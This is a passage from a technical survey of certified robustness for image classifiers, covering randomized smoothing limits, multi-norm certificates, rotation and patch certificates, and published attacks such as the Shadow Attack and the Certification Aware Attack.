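Cohen and colleagues argued that a classifier should tolerate more noise at higher resolution, because a larger picture of the same scene has more pixels per object and averaging neighbouring pixels cancels noise. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 pictures at three resolutions, where the certified ℓ∞ radius grew with resolution. The benefit did not appear on ImageNet, a real high-resolution task. At the same σ, ImageNet classifiers had about the same ℓ2 radii as CIFAR-10 classifiers, so their ℓ∞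 radii were smaller by a factor of nearly 7. People use large images mostly for tasks that need the detail, which averaging removes.

All of these limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), which derives the same rate in a different way, suggests collecting more information about the base classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found much theory about the problem and little work on solving it. It points to two remedies, sampling from a second noise distribution and reducing the dimension of the input. For example, a defender could reduce the dimension by averaging blocks of pixels to shrink a 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32. An attacker who moved every original value by 8 steps would still move each averaged value by at most 8 steps. The corners of the cube for the small image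 are 7 times closer to its center, so the noise can be 7 times weaker, but the classifier loses the detail in the original image.

Dimension also limits the ℓ2 radius, although less visibly. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on a 2021 result by Wu and colleagues that, for any continuous noise symmetric about zero, the ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√d times the typical length of the noise. Normal noise has a typical length of about σ√d, so the √d cancels and the bound is roughly 5σ. Certifying a radius of 1.0 on a 224 by 224 image therefore requires noise with a total length of at least about 78, or 0.2 per value. The 2025 method of Hong and colleagues tunes the noise separately to each pixel but still divides by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius from normal noise, so the later work has found ways around the limit without disproving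 it.

The limit does little harm on small images. In 2020 Blum and colleagues certified 62.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ changes of 2 steps by converting an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The best method without smoothing in their comparison certified 54.0 per cent. At larger ℓ∞ radii, defenders usually use bound propagation, which can certify ℓ∞ robustness directly.

### Certifying several norms at once

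If the attacker can choose the norm, a defender can try to certify against all the usual norms at once, each with its own budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, produced the first networks with such guarantees. They studied budgets for which no norm's region contains another's. On normally trained networks, none of the adversarial examples they found in the ℓ1 region lay in the ℓ∞ region, or vice versa, so blocking one set of attacks does not automatically block the other.

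Croce and Hein's method uses the fact that many networks are linear within small regions of the input space, where decision boundaries are flat. A flat boundary that misses both the ℓ1 region and the ℓ∞ region around an input also misses every point on a line between them, so certifying both regions also certifies the space between them. With an ℓ1 budget of 1.0 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the two regions alone guarantee an ℓ2 radius of 0.036. Adding the space between them raises this to 0.177, which is close to the square root of the product of the two budgets and does not shrink as the number of input dimensions grows. Croce and Hein train the network to widen its linear regions so that the argument applies.

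*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) uses bound propagation instead. Its training method computes bounds for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on each image, optimizes the worse one, and penalizes differences between the safety margins for the two norms. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results for budgets of 8 steps in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ1. The last column is the share of images certified against all three.

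| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Several norms, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Several norms, fine-tuned from the ℓ∞ network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

A defender who reported only the ℓ2 network's 56.5 per cent would have no guarantee against an attacker who moves every value by 8 steps. Training for several norms provides one, but the network trained this way from scratch has clean accuracy 29 points lower than the ℓ2 network. Most of that loss comes from requiring ℓ∞ robustness at 8 steps, since the network trained for ℓ∞ alone is nearly as inaccurate. The combined guarantee covers only 29.3 per cent of images, though these are small seven-layer networks and larger ones might do better.

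### When the radius is too large

A defender might instead keep one norm and enlarge the radius until it contains every plausible attack. The radius may then also contain images that show something else. On those images the correct answer changes but the certificate guarantees that the model's answer does not, so the model is provably wrong.

Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this kind of failure in 2019. They used changes of unlimited size that altered what a picture showed but left a network's internal representation the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such changes inside certified regions (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input within ε of the original that people label differently from the original but the model labels the same.

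Tramèr and colleagues worked with MNIST digits and a network with 87 per cent certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. Their program searches the data for the image of a different digit that is closest to the original, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then changes the original towards that image as far as the limit permits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people gave the digit the same new label.

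| Changes to the digits | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, up to 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, up to 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, up to 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, up to 0.4 | 88% |

The certified network behaved as its certificate guaranteed. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, it gave the original test label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the people on only 63 per cent. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12 per cent. The certificate's mathematics was correct, but the 87 per cent figure was not the network's accuracy under attack, because nobody had checked that the labels stayed the same out to 0.4.

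Training for robustness made models more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. On the automatically generated examples at 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33 per cent of the time, while a network adversarially trained for changes up to 0.3 never did. MNIST makes such training possible because its pixels are nearly all black or white. A model that rounds each pixel to black or white undoes any change smaller than 0.5, including a grey stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 for a human reader. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the problem, but the models trained for large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

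Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone could then train models to resist large changes, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often certified photograph classifiers fail this way. The underlying conflict also exists for photographs. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch looking unchanged. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, moves each value by about 12 steps. An ℓ2 radius that covers every change of up to 16 steps per value would be 24.3, which would also include the pineapple image.

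This problem would be solved by a distance measure that always placed pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues show that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with one labelled example of each class, you could classify every picture correctly by choosing the nearest example.

### Comparing a radius with distances in the data

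The usual reassurance is that real classes lie far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. After they removed a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from two of their four datasets, the smallest distance was about 3 to 7 times the usual attack budget on three datasets and 36 times on the fourth, a subset of ImageNet. They also proved that if classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust out to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, and an image moved by less than r is still nearest to its own class. Mangal and colleagues build on this result to argue that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict.

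A dataset contains only a sample of the possible pictures, so the nearest image of another class in it may be much further away than the nearest picture that a person would label differently. The next table gives the measured distances in brightness steps, beside class-changing alterations that Tramèr and colleagues made or cite from other groups. The ImageNet distances come from a subset of its classes, while the ImageNet alteration, which makes a cat look like a shower curtain, comes from the full set.

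| Data | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Half the smallest distance between classes | Alteration that can change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 steps | 94 steps | 77 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 27 steps | 25 steps |
| ImageNet | 1.3 steps | 23 steps | 16 steps |

In every row the alteration is smaller than half the distance between classes, the radius that would be safe under the separation argument. Measured separation is therefore only an upper limit on a sensible radius. The usual budgets are well below both figures, so the assumption that small changes preserve the label holds up for them. The MNIST certificate's radius of 0.4, or 102 steps, is above both.

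The distance between classes is also a poor guide to the radius that training can achieve. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that, for randomly corrupted images, the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with corruptions less than a fifth as large as the class distances suggested. One likely reason is that an image can lie closer to an image of another class than to images of its own, even when the classes are well separated, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out.

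Cullen and colleagues ask how a defender should interpret a certified radius of 2 on an unfamiliar dataset, where every other sample might lie within that distance, or none. The answer depends partly on image size. An ℓ2 radius of 2.0 covers a change of 9 steps to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture, more than the usual budget, but only 1.3 steps to every value of a 224 by 224 photograph. A defender can infer almost nothing about risk from the radius without comparing it with the distances between classes and with the changes an attacker could plausibly make.

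## Which image attacks fall outside the certificate?

An attacker who only wants a picture to look ordinary has no reason to keep the change small in any norm. Tilting or dimming a photograph, or putting a sticker on the object it shows, can leave the right label obvious to a person yet move the image well outside the radii that current methods certify. Researchers have built separate certificates for some of these changes, but each replaces the norm and the budget ε with another assumption about the attacker, such as the maximum tilt or sticker size, which the defender has to guess instead.

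### Smooth changes that earn a certificate

Most attacks target only the label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, targeted the certificate as well. A standard attack looks for the change δ that most increases the model's loss, the measure of error used in training, while the norm of δ stays under a limit. Their Shadow Attack removes the limit and subtracts three penalties from the loss L:

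maximize L(x + δ) − λc·C(δ) − λtv·TV(δ) − λs·Dissim(δ).

The C penalty grows with the average change in each colour channel, which keeps the whole picture from becoming much lighter or darker. The total variation penalty, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, which keeps the change smooth. The Dissim penalty grows as the changes to red, green and blue differ, which preserves the colour balance. The λ values set the weight of each penalty. The resulting δ is a soft pattern of light and shade that a person hardly notices, although nearly every pixel adds to its norm.

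Under randomized smoothing, a wrong label gets a large radius only if the classifier assigns it to noisy copies of the image far more often than any other label. The attack therefore averages its loss over 400 noisy copies and adjusts the perturbation δ over 300 steps so that the classifier assigns the copies to a chosen wrong class. It repeats this for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On images for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer, the attack always found an adversarial example, such as a picture of a black swan classified as a "hook". A stricter version, which adds the same pattern to all three colour channels, succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time.

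The next table gives the mean certified radius for unaltered pictures and for attacked ones.

| Data | σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

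Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked pictures have larger radii on average. This is true for CIFAR-10 at every noise level, but on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels the attacked radii are nearly 40 per cent smaller. Trying all 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet picture took too much computation, so they tried ten. An attacker with more computing power might reach larger radii.

Suppose a defender at σ = 0.5 rejects every input with a radius below 0.5. Judging by the means and spreads in the paper, this rule would reject most of the attacked ImageNet pictures and keep most of the unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, it would reject about half of the unaltered pictures and let most of the attacks through. Defenders would have to run the attack on their own model to find out which case applied.

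Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificate on an attacked image is "still technically correct". The model labels the original and attacked images differently, so their certified regions cannot overlap, and the attacker must have changed the image by at least the sum of the two radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radii add up to about 1.1, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 5 brightness steps. For ImageNet at the same σ, they add up to 1.0, or less than one step per value. These are minimum distances, but they suggest how little visible change an attacker may need on a large image.

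The attack also works beyond ordinary smoothing. On a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that had also undergone adversarial training, attacked pictures had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for unaltered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks certified by bound propagation, using the certifier's own bounds as the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, the larger networks gave the right label and a certificate to 29 per cent of unaltered pictures, and a wrong label and a certificate to 33 per cent of attacked ones. For a budget of 2 steps, the paper's figures are inconsistent. The share of attacked pictures that received certificates is about 15 per cent in the text, but about half is implied by the table. Attacks that targeted only the label produced certificates much less often.

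### Rotations, shifts and warps

Cullen and colleagues cite rotations and shifts as attacks that norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover. But a rotation gives the attacker only one number to choose, the angle, and a shift gives them two. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to certify that the model's answer stays the same whichever angle or shift the attacker picks within a range fixed in advance.

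Shifts are the simplest case. The defender shifts many copies of the picture by random distances drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, now measured in pixels, and takes the majority vote of the classifier's predictions. If the attacker shifts the picture first, the centre of that distribution moves by the same amount, so the usual smoothing formula gives a radius in pixels. The random shifts have two dimensions instead of 150,528, which makes the √d loss in ℓ∞ certificates unimportant. The sampling limit of 3.8σ still applies. It is 76 pixels when σ is 20, so the method certified no ImageNet pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels at that setting, compared with 50 per cent at σ = 30.

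Brightness, contrast and blur work in a similar way, because applying one of them twice is the same as applying it once at a different setting. Rotation is harder. A computer that rotates a picture has to calculate each new pixel from several old ones, and the rounding means that a turn of 10° followed by one of 20° gives a slightly different picture from a single turn of 30°. Li and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

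1. They choose closely spaced angles across the whole range, 556 of them for CIFAR-10.
2. They calculate an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest chosen angle.
3. They run ordinary ℓ2 smoothing on the picture at each chosen angle. If every run gives the same label with a radius above M, no angle in the range can change the answer.

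On ImageNet, certification usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per picture.

For rotations of up to 30° in either direction, the method certified 30.4 per cent of 500 ImageNet test pictures. The smoothed model labelled 46.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 74.4 per cent for an undefended model of the same design. Under the worst rotations that Li and colleagues could find, the smoothed model's accuracy was 37.8 per cent and the undefended model's was 37.0 per cent. If the attacker could only rotate pictures, the defender would therefore have lost 28 points of ordinary accuracy and gained a guarantee but almost no measured robustness. The smoothed model had a larger advantage when the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 20 per cent. Its accuracy was then 36.8 per cent, with 26.8 per cent certified, while the undefended model's fell to 21.2 per cent.

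An earlier paper, *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), reported certified robustness to rotations of 30° for half the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version with a few broad classes. Li and colleagues credit its method with 16 per cent on the full ImageNet. That figure holds only under the stronger assumption that the attacker draws the angle at random from a known distribution, whereas a real attacker would look for the worst angle.

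The defender has to choose the range before knowing what the attacker will do. Li and colleagues recertified the same ImageNet models over wider ranges to see what happens when the range is too narrow. In the table's rotation, contrast and scaling rows, the attacker can also change the brightness somewhat.

| Change | Assumed range | Certified | Wider range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 40% | 70.0% | 50% | 69.6% |
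| Shift | 100 pixels | 50.0% | 110 pixels | 46.8% |
| Rotation | 30° | 26.8% | 45° | 21.8% |
| Contrast | 40% | 61.4% | 50% | 45.0% |
| Scaling | 30% | 23.4% | 50% | 11.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not degrade sharply beyond the assumed range. The brightness and shift results support this conclusion, but the share of certified pictures falls by a quarter for contrast and by half for scaling. If a defender assumed a limit of 30° and an attacker used 45°, the guarantee would still hold for about four-fifths of the certified pictures, but the defender would not know which ones without repeating the certification at 45°.

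A certificate gives no guarantee against kinds of image change it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues tested a certified model, built to resist combinations of blur, shift, brightness and contrast, on 19 types of damage at the highest severity. Its average accuracy on ImageNet was 21.9 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for an undefended model and 25.7 per cent for AugMix, a training method that offers no certificate. The certified model did better than the undefended one on elastic warping (23.6 against 14.8 per cent) but worse on fog (18.0 against 24.0 per cent). The damage was random, and an attacker who chose it deliberately would probably do more harm.

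Warping is hard to certify because each part of the image can move differently, so a warp takes many more numbers to describe than a rotation. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that earlier smoothing methods covered only transformations with convenient mathematical properties, and it aims to extend them to more complex ones. Any such extension still requires the defender to specify the transformations in advance.

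### Patches, glasses and clothes

Adversarial patches change an image by far more, measured in ℓ2, than norm-based certificates cover. They are also a more practical threat than faint noise over a whole picture, because attackers can print a patch and put it in front of a camera.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested Cohen and colleagues' smoothing against two attacks that fall outside its certificate. In one, a person wears glasses with a computed pattern on the frames, which cover 6.5 per cent of the picture, and the model has to identify the wearer from among ten people. At every noise level, accuracy was below 20 per cent even under fairly weak attacks, and strong attacks often reduced it to nearly zero. In the other, the attacker puts stickers on stop signs. The best smoothed model correctly classified slightly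 more than 60 per cent of 40 signs with stickers, nearly 40 points below its accuracy on clean signs.

Wu and colleagues added the glasses and stickers to digital images instead of photographing real ones, so their attacker was somewhat stronger than one who has to deal with printers and camera angles. The same models did much better against the norm-bounded attacks they had trained for, which suggests that they failed because the threat model was wrong for glasses and stickers, not because they were weak in general.

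Certificates designed for patches do much better. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers part of the picture with a mask and has the model label the result, then repeats this with the mask in 36 positions, spaced so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If all 36 labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds a second mask in every position. If the first mask hid the patch, none of these pictures contains it, so the model should give them all the same label, and the defence returns that label. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, the labels will normally disagree, and the defence rejects that candidate. The proof requires the model to give the true label under every possible pair of masks. On ImageNet, this was true of 62.1 per cent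 of pictures for a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image, and the defence's accuracy on unattacked pictures was 83.9 per cent.

The mask size depends on the patch size that the defender assumes. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the paper's formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, spaced 33 pixels apart. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second starts at pixel 33. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 sticks out of both by one pixel, so no mask covers it completely. An attacker who knows the mask positions can put it there. A strip one pixel wide may well be too small to fool the model, but the proof no longer applies, and larger patches leave more uncovered.

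Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. The certification check depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for a 64-pixel patch certifies 46.1 per cent of pictures even if every real patch is 32 pixels wide. Preparing for 32 pixels would certify 62.1 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered pictures is almost the same either way. For a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image, the certified share drops to 20.5 per cent. This strategy is limited because a large patch can hide the object itself, and then no defence can recover the label. *PatchGuard* (2020) shows examples in which a 96-pixel block covers the whole object.

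The defender also has to guess the shape and number of patches. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) points out that a certificate against square patches also covers other shapes that fit inside the square, but a long thin strip of the same area does not fit. To handle this, Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles that between them cover every rectangle with up to 1 per cent of the pixels, and built masks for all six. They tested this and a two-patch version on 500 ImageNet images.

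| What the attacker may add | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square, 2% of the image | 63.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

Two small patches are harder to certify against than one patch with the same total area, because the masks have to hide both.

Published results rarely explore different patch sizes. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses 32-pixel patches on ImageNet and 35-pixel patches on CIFAR-100, as earlier papers had. A shared size makes methods comparable, but it doesn't show how large attackers' stickers will be. Another type of patch defence hides different parts of the image and takes a vote among the model's predictions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*,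 found that earlier voting methods gave no useful guarantee on ImageNet once the patch was 96 pixels wide. Their own method reached up to 57.3 per cent at that size, but it guarantees only that the true label stays among the model's top few answers.

MRCert, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2026, can certify images that already carry a patch. This is guaranteed only if the classifier gives the right answer under sets of up to four masks, which is as demanding as resisting two patches. For 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, 57.8 per cent of clean images received a certificate, but only 38.7 per cent were guaranteed to keep it after an attacker added any single patch. For 32-pixel patches, the figures were 39.5 and 15.6 per cent.

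Clothing makes the size problem worse. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on detectors that find people in images. The first tests varied the width of a patch on each person, using a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. At the usual width, the defended detector scored at least 53 per cent in average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, against 37 per cent for an undefended one. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide and designed with the defence in mind, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

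They then designed a pattern to cover a shirt and trousers, printed it on cloth, and filmed two actors turning round in the clothes. The undefended detector missed the person in 96 per cent of frames. The same set of clothes made nine defended versions of the detector each miss the person in more than 64 per cent of frames. None of the nine defences issues a certificate, so the experiment did not break any proof. But masking defences would have difficulty with such an attack, because a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide most of the person.

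### Colours and generated images

Changes in brightness and contrast are among the easiest to certify, at least if the attacker applies the same change to every pixel. Li and colleagues let the attacker replace each value x with (1 + c)x + b, which leaves only two numbers to choose. With b limited to 40 per cent, the worst brightness changes reduced an undefended ImageNet model's accuracy from 74.4 to 18.4 per cent. The smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 70.0 per cent and lost only about two points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. When the attacker could also vary the contrast by up to 40 per cent, the undefended model's accuracy fell to zero, and the smoothed model's certified accuracy was 61.4 per cent.

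The guarantee depends on that formula. In the test on 19 types of damage, the model built to resist blur, shift, brightness and contrast together labelled only 35.8 per cent of the severely brightened ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 56.8 per cent for the undefended model. A likely cause is the accuracy lost in making the combined model resist four kinds of change. Li and colleagues suggest that severe changes may have made the pictures hard even for people to recognize, but that cannot be the main reason here, since the undefended model still labelled more than half of them correctly.

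Attackers can also choose colours more freely. Ghiasi and colleagues reproduced an older attack that keeps a picture's brightness fixed and looks for the smallest change in colour saturation that alters the label. In their example, the attack removed all the colour. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes later methods such as ColorFool, which recolours a picture according to what it shows, and Natural Color Fool, which uses realistic colour distributions. A certificate for one uniform change of brightness and contrast covers none of these attacks. To extend it, the defender would have to state which parts of a picture an attacker may recolour, and by how much.

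Attacks that use image generators are even less constrained. According to the same 2026 paper, DiffAttack converts a picture into a diffusion model's internal representation, alters that representation and turns it back into a picture. AdvDiff generates new pictures while steering the process towards a wrong label. NatADiff steers generation towards the overlap between the true class and the attacker's target class, so some of its successes may be ambiguous pictures rather than clear mistakes by the classifier.

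A defender cannot use an ℓp certificate to tell whether an image generated from scratch is an attack. The guarantee in Theorem 5.4 assumes that the attacker changed an original image by at most ε, and here there is no original.

Recent attack papers have tested generated images mostly against defences that offer no formal guarantee. One such defence, DiffPure, adds some noise to an input and uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) found that DiffPure noticeably weakened an ordinary gradient attack, but that AdvDiff's success rate rose after the cleaning. A plausible explanation is that the cleaning makes a picture more like a diffusion model's output, and AdvDiff's pictures already come from a diffusion model. *ScoreAdv* (2025) suggests something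 similar for its own images, which are also made by a diffusion model.

This may matter for randomized smoothing, because many of its strongest versions also clean their noisy copies with a diffusion model. The certificate would remain valid, but the cleaning would be unlikely to turn a misleading generated picture back into an easy one. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) includes randomized smoothing among five defences that it tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack alters a compressed version of each picture, in which 4,096 numbers stand for 196,608 pixel values, and a small change to those numbers can become a large, coordinated change in the picture. The experiment counts wrong answers, not how many of them the smoothed classifier certified.

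A certificate for generated images would probably have to work like the one for rotations, but with random changes to the generator's inputs instead of random angles. Li and colleagues say that their method could extend to some attacks that use generative models, if the attacker controls only a few features. The defender would then have to know which generator the attacker used and how far its inputs could move. An attacker could make that knowledge useless by switching generators.

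## Can publishing or acting on certificates help an attacker?

A certificate can help an attacker in two ways. If the defender publishes the certified radius, the attacker knows that no smaller perturbation will succeed and can search only beyond it. If the system rejects inputs it can't certify, an attacker can cause rejections on purpose.

### Searching with the certificate

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Certification Aware Attack, which exploits the certified radius. The attacker looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that gives an input a new label. The altered input must also have a nonzero certified radius, because a radius of zero would probably trigger an inspection. Against a smoothed classifier, the attacker knows the noise level σ and can compute gradients of the vote shares.

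The attack starts by finding the direction in which the gap between the two leading vote shares shrinks fastest. Most attacks have to guess how far to step, but here the attacker knows that no point within the certified radius has a different label. The attack therefore steps slightly beyond the radius, computes a new certificate there, and repeats until the label changes. Each step also lands outside every region certified in earlier steps.

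Once an attacker finds a misclassified point, its certificate can help them move closer to the original input. The certificate guarantees the same wrong label everywhere within its radius, so the attacker can move straight towards the original by slightly less than that radius. Suppose the search ends 2.0 from the original, at a point with a certified radius of 0.6. Moving back 0.57 leaves a distance of 1.43. If the certified radius at the new point is 0.2, another step of 0.19 reduces the distance to 1.24. The final example still lies outside the original's certified region.

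### How much smaller are the attacks?

Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on smoothed classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at two noise levels, and compared it with four attacks that ignore certificates. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes fixed-length steps that increase the model's error. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the size of the change to the input plus a penalty for failing to change the label. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and DeepFool steps towards the decision boundary as if it were flat. All four targeted the smoothed classifier's vote shares, not the base classifier.

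PGD was the strongest competing attack. The table includes only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, and the median sizes include only successful attacks. The last column shows the share of attacked images on which the Certification Aware Attack found the smallest change of all the methods.

| Data | σ | Success: Certification Aware | Success: PGD | Median size: Certification Aware | Median size: PGD | Smallest change |
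|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 73% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 92% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 84% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 63% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack finds the smallest change "74% more often than comparable attacks", and its median change is more than 10 per cent smaller. The second figure is consistent with the table, where the average reduction is 11 per cent on MNIST and 12 per cent on CIFAR-10. The 74 per cent figure appears nowhere else in the paper. The text also gives the table's last entry as 54 per cent, but the table shows 63.

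On ImageNet, the Certification Aware Attack's median change to an image is about half the size of PGD's, but the two medians cover different images. PGD succeeded on many more, and if the extra images were harder to attack, they would have raised its median. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer on ImageNet would do better with PGD, or could run both attacks and keep the smaller change. The Certification Aware Attack's main advantage there is speed, at about 5 seconds per image against 50.

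Whether a smaller change helps an attacker depends on how inputs are checked. A person would be unlikely to see the change made by either the Certification Aware Attack or PGD. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, the median ImageNet changes at σ = 0.5 are 0.7 of a brightness step per value for the Certification Aware Attack and 1.3 for PGD. A system that rejects inputs with small certified radii would catch many of the smallest adversarial examples, because they end close to the decision boundary. An attacker could respond by moving back toward the original image only while the radius stays above the system's threshold, but this would leave a larger change. The Shadow Attack goes further and gives up small changes altogether to get a larger certificate.

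Cullen and colleagues report that the attack also worked against bound propagation and outperformed PGD there, but they tested only a small MNIST network and had not fully tuned either attack. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network trained to enlarge its certified radii, the attack's advantage shrank as σ rose. At σ = 1.0, it succeeded on 59 per cent of images, compared with 98 per cent for PGD, and found the smallest change on 43 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for PGD.

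None of these comparisons isolates what the certificate contributes. An attacker who has found a misclassified point can also get closer to the original input with a binary search along the line between them. Ten label tests locate a change of label to within a thousandth of the line's length. PGD followed by this search might achieve much of the improvement without a certificate, but Cullen and colleagues did not test that combination.

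Defenders can use the attack too, because a successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while the certificate gives a lower limit. The typical attack's perturbation was 56 per cent larger than the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 127 to 157 per cent larger on ImageNet. The true distance lies between the two limits, so the ImageNet certificates may be well below it.

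### Would secrecy help?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that defenders should treat certificates as highly confidential. Hiding only the radius of a smoothed classifier would not be enough, because anyone with the vote shares and σ can compute it. They therefore advise releasing only the predicted label. Even a rough value of σ can help an attacker. In some settings, the attack still found smaller changes when the attacker overestimated σ by 50 per cent.

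Keeping certificates secret doesn't help against an attacker who has the model, such as anyone who downloads published weights, because they can compute every certificate themselves. Certificates are supposed to withstand this kind of attacker, who is also the most similar to the attackers in the experiments, who had access to gradients.

The advice matters more when people can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. A published radius shrinks as an input approaches the boundary, so an attacker could try many small changes and keep those that reduce it. If the system returns only labels, most small changes leave the output the same. Cullen and colleagues expect a determined attacker to train a substitute model and attack that instead, which would take more effort. They left the question of how well secrecy works to future research, and their experiments do not show how much a published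 radius helps an attacker who lacks access to the model's gradients.

A system that abstains reveals some information about its certificates, even if the operator keeps them secret. If it answers only when the certified radius is at least ε, an attacker can move an input step by step until the system stops answering, and so find a point where the radius is about ε. Secrecy also means that honest users have to trust the operator's checks without seeing them.

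Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that the certified radius does not measure how much effort an attack requires, because attackers can exploit certificates. They are right about computation, since exploiting a certificate reduces the amount an attack needs. But the radius is still a valid lower limit on the size of the change an attacker must make to the input, and knowing the radius does not let an attacker succeed with a smaller change.

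### Forcing the system to abstain

An operator can keep certificates private and still act on them. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes checking each input's robustness radius as it arrives, because correctly classified inputs tended to have much larger radii than misclassified ones, including adversarial examples. If the system rejects inputs with small radii, an attacker can also succeed by making it refuse a good input.

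Let R be the true robust radius of an input x, the distance from x to the nearest input b that the model labels differently. The attacker can change x by a distance of at most ε, and the system checks that the label is constant within ε of whatever input it receives. Suppose R is more than ε but less than 2ε.

1. The attacker moves x by ε straight towards b, to a point z.
2. Because ε is less than R, the model gives z the same label as x.
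3. The distance from z to b is R − ε, which is less than ε. The region around z therefore contains an input with a different label, and any sound check must fail.

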